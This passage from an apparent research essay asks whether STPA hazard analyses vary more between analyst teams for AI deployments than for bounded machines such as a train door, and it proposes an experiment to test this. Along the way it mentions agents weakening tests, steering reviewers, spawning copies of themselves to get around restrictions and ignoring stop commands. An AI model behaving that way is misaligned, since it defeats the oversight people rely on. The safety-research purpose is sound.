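A regulator might well refuse to approve the train on this basis. The claim is still more useful than "the STPA identified all unsafe control actions", because the regulator can see the problem and ask for a specific remedy, such as a third analysis or a mechanical lock that protects against causes nobody has listed. The claim also states what the teams left out. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

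The safety case should include evidence that the second team worked independently. It should record who trained each team, whether the teams had the same facilitator, which templates they used and when they first saw each other's work. The teams should exchange results only after both have handed in their control structures, UCAs and loss scenarios. The safety case should then give the overlap for each of these outputs, along with the original lists, so that an assessor can check the matching.

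Reviewers need to look for gaps in both analyses as well as mistakes in the entries. Rae and colleagues' list of flaws in numerical risk assessments is a useful starting point. The major omissions it lists include natural disasters and other outside events, human and software contributions to accidents, organisational failures, and phases such as start-up, maintenance and disposal. Reviewers can check an STPA for all of these, even if the two teams agree completely.

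Sadeghi's thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, proposes 15 tests of whether an STPA analysis is comprehensive, accurate and credible. In two preliminary studies, Sadeghi found that researchers do not commonly validate their risk and hazard analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to validate theirs. STPA experts interviewed for the thesis liked having a systematic way to check each step. That suggests the tests are reasonable, but Sadeghi acknowledges that they need further testing in practice. Until someone shows that the tests catch real omissions, passing all 15 will be evidence of careful work but not of a particular level of coverage.

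The claim should also include a plan for handling newly found dangers. Once the train is in service, the railway can compare every door incident and near miss with the 32 UCAs. If an incident matches none of them, the railway has found one of the missing UCAs and should check whether the existing safeguards would have prevented an injury. It should also ask why both teams missed it, because if they forgot a controller or operating phase, they may have missed other UCAs too.

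## Whether AI systems with unclear boundaries make the variability larger

The designers of the train door in the earlier examples can list its four commands before anyone starts an STPA. Nobody can write such a list for an AI system that answers in ordinary language or writes and runs its own code. Analysts of these systems have more to decide for themselves, so their results might differ more.

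Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that independent teams with the same method and training agree less about an AI deployment than about a bounded machine. A *bounded machine* has a specification that settles its parts and commands, as the train door does. An *AI deployment* is an AI model together with the people, tools and organisations that put it to a particular use. If J is the average Jaccard index over all pairs of teams, the prediction is:

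> J for the AI deployment < J for the bounded machine

Unclear boundaries could make results vary more in one step of STPA but not in another. For example, teams might agree about an AI system's hazards as much as they do about a door's, but then draw very different control structures.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether unclear boundaries in AI systems make STPA results vary more between analysts, or to have measured how closely several teams' STPA results agree for the same AI system.

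### The closest studies

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an insulin pump that learns how much to inject, and software that turns written descriptions into images. The lead author did all three analyses and checked the hazards with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the work. No system had a second analysis to compare with the first.

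The paper acknowledges that an analyst's values and perspective affect the result. It suggests having several analysts, perhaps chosen for their differences, do the analysis and compare their lists. Students in a graduate course also tried the guideline, but the paper gives no figure for how much they agreed.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues asked six participants to extend a map of the same system, Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The researchers drew the first map, mostly from the municipality's public register of algorithms, and gave each participant a copy. The participants had 40 minutes alone to add what was missing, and another 40 to compare notes and add more.

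People added different things depending on where they worked. The two municipal staff members added the politicians above the program, from the city's aldermen up to the national senate. The two people from civil society organisations added routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. The two from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that could help an applicant. One of them called the mapping "a completely different way of thinking" from their own.

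Three analysts with these backgrounds would probably have drawn different control structures if they had worked separately, but the study did not measure agreement. Everyone started from the same map, talked to others before finishing, and did only the second step of STPA. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves. Avola also applies written rules rather than learning from data, so the differences cannot come from machine learning.

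The six maps could still give a rough first figure for how much they overlap. They form 15 pairs, three by people from the same kind of organisation and 12 by people from different kinds. If the maps overlapped much more within the three same-kind pairs than within the other 12, the participants' backgrounds would be a likely reason.

### Controller or controlled process

Who controls whom in an AI system can depend on how people use it. The warning system that Rismani and colleagues studied alerts doctors when a baby may have an infection. An analyst would draw the alert as feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert works as a command and the software becomes a controller.

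The hospital's rules may not settle where the software belongs in the control structure. The alert might officially be advice, but doctors on a busy night shift might order a blood test whenever it sounds. A team that goes by the rules would draw the software below the doctor, while one that goes by actual practice would draw it above, and both could defend their choice.

An STPA in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives an idea of how much this choice could change an analysis. It covers a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code, inside a company that develops such models. The agent is one of three controllers, and its two commands, writing code and executing instructions on the company's computers, account for 6 of the 22 unsafe control actions (UCAs). A second team that drew the agent only as something people control, but agreed about everything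 else, would have the other 16 UCAs, an overlap of 16/22, or 0.73. That team might recover some of the missing dangers in STPA's fourth step, when it asked why the agent might not respond properly to a command.

The same researchers also examined published safety documents with a related method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for gaps in a plan. Their STECA model has 15 controllers, but the coding agent appears only as a controlled process. This is not a mistake, because the two methods have different purposes, but it means that one group of researchers had reasons to model the same agent both as a controller and as a controlled process.

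The 15 controllers include a person who approves or rejects the agent's code. The STPA has no command for approving code, so an analyst working through its seven commands would never reach a UCA such as "the reviewer approves code that contains a backdoor". The researchers deliberately kept the STPA diagram coarse, and one of their hazards covers code that nobody has properly checked. Even so, a team that started from the more detailed diagram would have more UCAs to find.

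### Who belongs inside the system

The handbook advises drawing the boundary around what the system's designers have some control over. In an AI deployment, several organisations could claim to be the designer. One company trains the model, another writes its instructions and connects it to a database, and the users decide what to ask it. A regulator may set conditions for all of them.

Published analyses set the system boundary in different places. The coding-agent analysis sets it at the edge of the company that develops the model and leaves loss of life to a separate analysis from society's point of view. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studies a similar situation, an AI agent that might steal code from the company using it. It covers only the period when the agent is in use, not the testing beforehand. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the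 mistake would fall outside this system but inside one that included the testers.

The word "control" can mislead a team about what to include. In AI safety research, Mylius explains, "AI control" means safeguards that prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. In STPA, control covers commands and constraints of any kind. A team thinking of the narrower meaning might leave out ordinary management decisions.

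General-purpose systems are harder still, because nobody knows all their uses. For the image software, Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around making and sharing one kind of output, such as the sketches an artist uses to plan a video. Another team could have chosen advertising or schoolwork and found different hazards.

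The researchers list losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation for this system. A team that counted only deaths and injuries as losses would start its analysis with none of these. The researchers point out that people agree that an aircraft that could crash is unsafe, but disagree about which effects of AI are harmful.

### Commands in ordinary language

A coding agent can produce any text. The analysis of the agent treats everything it writes as one command, "write code", with a single UCA for code that contains security holes, backdoors or other harmful content. It also treats the instructions an engineer types to the agent as one command.

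Another team could divide the agent's output by what it does, such as editing a program, changing a test or altering access settings. This would lower the overlap between the two teams' lists if each entry may match only one entry in the other list, but it could also reveal new dangers. A team with a separate entry for changing a test has to ask what happens if the agent weakens a test that would have caught its own mistake, which a team with one broad entry may never consider. Analysts can usually base their categories for a machine's commands on its specification, but they have to invent categories for free text, and two teams are unlikely to invent the same ones.

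The same text can also both inform and influence its reader. The coding agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code is for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that reviewers who read the explanation tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. One team might draw the explanation as feedback that helps the reviewer. Another might draw it as a way for the agent to steer the reviewer, and only this team would look for UCAs in it.

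Rismani and colleagues found that the third step of STPA needed little change for AI systems, but that a command's safety often depended more on its social context than on its timing. Analysts can define "too late" for a train door as a number of seconds, but to decide whether a false image is unsafe, they have to judge who will see it and what those people will believe.

### Tools and permissions that change

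Suppose that on Monday a coding agent can only suggest changes to a company's code, and on Thursday an engineer also lets it run commands on the company's computers. A team that draws its diagram on Monday has no reason to include this second ability. A more cautious team might include every tool the agent could ever receive, and a third might treat each set of permissions as a separate system.

The coding-agent analysis deals with this by making "change permissions" a command with three unsafe control actions (UCAs). In one of them, an engineer does not remove permissions that the agent's task doesn't require. This approach requires someone to be in charge of permissions. In AI companies' published safety documents, the researchers found no named person or team responsible for the policy on what a model may access. They recorded the gap, but another team might have assumed someone was responsible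 and added a controller.

The agent may also change the structure. According to the same paper, OpenAI has flagged cases where its coding agents called other copies of the same model to get around restrictions. Analysts would have to decide whether each copy is a new controller or part of the first.

A company can replace the model with a more capable one overnight, leaving the diagram unchanged and the monitoring still set up for the old model. Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA does not usually consider losses from changing abilities. If one team expects upgrades and another treats the current version as permanent, only the first will write scenarios about upgrades.

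Some of this variability comes from changes in the AI system rather than disagreement between analysts. If two teams work a month apart, the system's version, tools or permissions may have changed in between. An experimenter would have to keep these fixed, or the score would count real changes as differences of opinion.

### Two analyses of loss of control

Two recent papers use STPA to study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. One is the coding-agent paper of June 2026. The other is *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025). Its worked example is an AI agent that reads suspects' chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats.

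| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI agent that monitors chats | AI agent that writes code |
| Role of the AI agent | Part of the controlled process | Both controller and controlled process |
| Losses | 1 | 6 |
| Hazards | 1 | 8 |
| Controllers | Human operators, drawn as one controller | 3: the safety team, an engineer and the agent |
| UCAs | 4 | 22 |

The lengths of the UCA lists alone would limit the Jaccard index to 4/22, or 0.18. The papers analyse different systems for different purposes, so this figure is not evidence about how far analysts agree. Barrett and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a set of prompts for finding causes, and wrote only one UCA for each of the four types. They list five ways for the overseers to intervene, so a full table would have had 20 cells. They also left regulators, managers and interactions between several AI agents out of scope.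 The two papers share an author, Fillingham, so even a close match would not have shown that independent analysts agree.

Some of the differences are more informative because either group could have chosen differently. Suppose an agent keeps working after a person tells it to stop. In the June analysis, this is a UCA by the agent, which writes code after an engineer has cancelled the task. In the December framework, the agent is part of the controlled process, so the same event is a correct command that the process does not carry out.

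Barrett and colleagues classify such cases in more than one way. In their text, they treat an AI that obeys only when obedience suits its own goals as a problem with the controlled process. In a table in the same paper, they list this scenario under unsafe control actions and attribute it to the human controller's mistaken beliefs about the AI.

The papers also treat shutdown differently. In one of the four UCAs in the December example, an overseer takes the agent out of service, wrongly concludes that it is safe, and puts it back to work. The June analysis has two commands for shutting down an agent, one for the engineer and one for the safety team, but no UCA about restarting it too soon. Its column for commands that stop too soon or last too long is empty. Either group could have adopted the other's view of whether shutdown is a single event or a lasting state.

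The June analysis also illustrates how much a score could depend on the level of detail. The researchers produced about 250 loss scenarios with a language model's help. They found these too specific to work with and grouped them into 35 general ones, such as a controller assuming that someone else will deal with the problem.

If two teams each wrote 100 specific scenarios, chosen at random from 1,000 possible ones spread evenly over 35 general types, they would share about ten scenarios, a Jaccard index of 0.05. But each team would have covered about 33 of the 35 types, so comparing types would give an index of about 0.90. Anyone testing the hypothesis could therefore find almost no agreement about AI, or almost complete agreement, in the same two reports, depending on whether they compared specific scenarios or general types.

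### Three healthcare teams

Some indirect evidence comes from the healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), whose three AcciMap teams agreed more about factors close to the accident than about organisational ones. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

Even if all 15 of the first team's links were among the second team's 31, their Jaccard index would be only 15/31, or 0.48. The highest possible values for the other two pairs of teams are 0.71 and 0.68. The real figures were probably lower, since the counts do not show that any two teams drew the same links.

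If STPA follows the same pattern, teams should agree fairly well about the people who work directly with an AI system and less well about managers, suppliers and regulators. The evidence for this is weak because Igene and colleagues compared the factors qualitatively, used a method other than STPA, and started from something that had already gone wrong. Their teams also disagreed about organisations when no AI was involved, which raises a doubt about the hypothesis that unclear boundaries in AI systems increase the variability.

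### Whether AI is the cause

Organisations had unclear boundaries long before they used AI. Someone analysing how a hospital gives out medicines has to decide whether the drug manufacturer, the agency that supplies temporary nurses and the health ministry are part of the system. STPA analysts have always had to model people too, and a human adviser's answers are as open-ended as a language model's.

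Analysts could also disagree about whether Avola, the rule-based benefits program, is a controller, just as they could about the infection warning. Officially, the caseworker makes every decision. But a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. De Troya and colleagues suggest that time pressure, or having to justify any disagreement with the program, might lead caseworkers to follow it.

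The coding-agent paper expects different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. It describes this as a standard property of such methods, not a flaw specific to its own application. The paper had no second analysis to check this against, but its view does not support the idea that AI increases this variability.

Some AI systems also have fairly clear boundaries. The insulin pump's main output is a dose, and Rismani and colleagues found it clear that the software was in control during operation. Two teams might agree about the pump almost as much as they would about a train door. They would probably agree much less about the image software, because its uses are open-ended and its harms are contested. Both systems use machine learning, so machine learning would not explain the difference.

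A fixed description of the deployment might remove much of the disagreement. It could state the model's version, tools and permissions, who must approve its work, which organisations are inside the system, and which losses count. The coding-agent paper does part of this by listing the safeguards it assumes, with a source for each. Two teams with the same description could still divide the agent's text into different commands, but they would agree on whether the regulator is inside the system.

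Like any shared template, such a description could lead both teams to miss the same thing, for example the company that supplies the agent's tools. It also goes out of date when somebody gives the agent a new permission.

The hypothesis is probably true of the broad, open-ended deployments that worry safety analysts most, because these deployments leave the analyst so many choices. It is much less certain whether AI itself adds variability beyond what comes from the number of people and organisations involved.

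### An experiment that would decide it

In the basic experiment, some teams would analyse a bounded machine, such as the train door, and others would analyse an AI deployment, such as a benefits office where a language model reads applications and recommends decisions. For each system, half the teams would receive a finished control structure and half would draw their own. The researchers would randomly assign several teams to each of these four conditions and give everyone the same training.

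This would show whether teams agree less about the AI deployment and how much of the difference enters when they draw the diagram. It would not separate the effect of AI from that of social breadth, because a benefits office involves many more people than a door. A third system could do so: the same office with a rule-based program in place of the language model. The staff, applicants, complaint routes and losses would stay the same, and only the software would change. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

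| Average Jaccard index for UCAs | Control structure supplied | Teams draw their own |
|---|---|---|
| Train door | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Benefits office with rule-based program | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Benefits office with language model | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When teams draw their own diagrams, the office with the language model scores 0.30 lower than the door. The office with the rule-based program scores 0.20 lower than the door, so two-thirds of the gap is not due to AI. The language model accounts for the remaining 0.10. When teams receive diagrams instead, the language model lowers the score by only 0.05, which suggests that about half of its effect arises when teams draw the control structure.

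To make the comparison fair, the three sets of documents should be about equally long, and the supplied diagrams should have the same number of commands. Teams should have as much time as they need, because a deadline would affect the larger systems more. The researchers would also have to score each step separately and decide in advance how detailed the UCAs and loss scenarios should be.

Each team should record which people it placed inside the system, what role it gave the software, how it divided the software's output into commands, and which permissions it assumed. The researchers could then trace unmatched UCAs to these choices. They could also give another group of teams a fixed description of the deployment but no diagram, to test whether the description alone removes most of the disagreement.

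The experiment would need many teams. In the CAST experiment, the middle half of the scores for pairs of analysts spanned about 0.2. Suppose scores for pairs of STPA teams vary as much, and half of the variance comes from some teams being generally closer to the rest than others. With six teams in each cell, the margin of error for the difference between two cells would be about ±0.18. That might be just small enough to detect the invented effect of social breadth, but not that of the language model. With 20 teams in each cell, the margin would be about ±0.09, barely small enough to detect a difference of 0.10.

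Few researchers could recruit 120 teams to fill all six groups. A smaller study could start with the two groups that analyse the benefits office and draw their own diagrams. This would take 40 teams and directly test whether replacing a rule-based program with a language model makes analysts disagree more.
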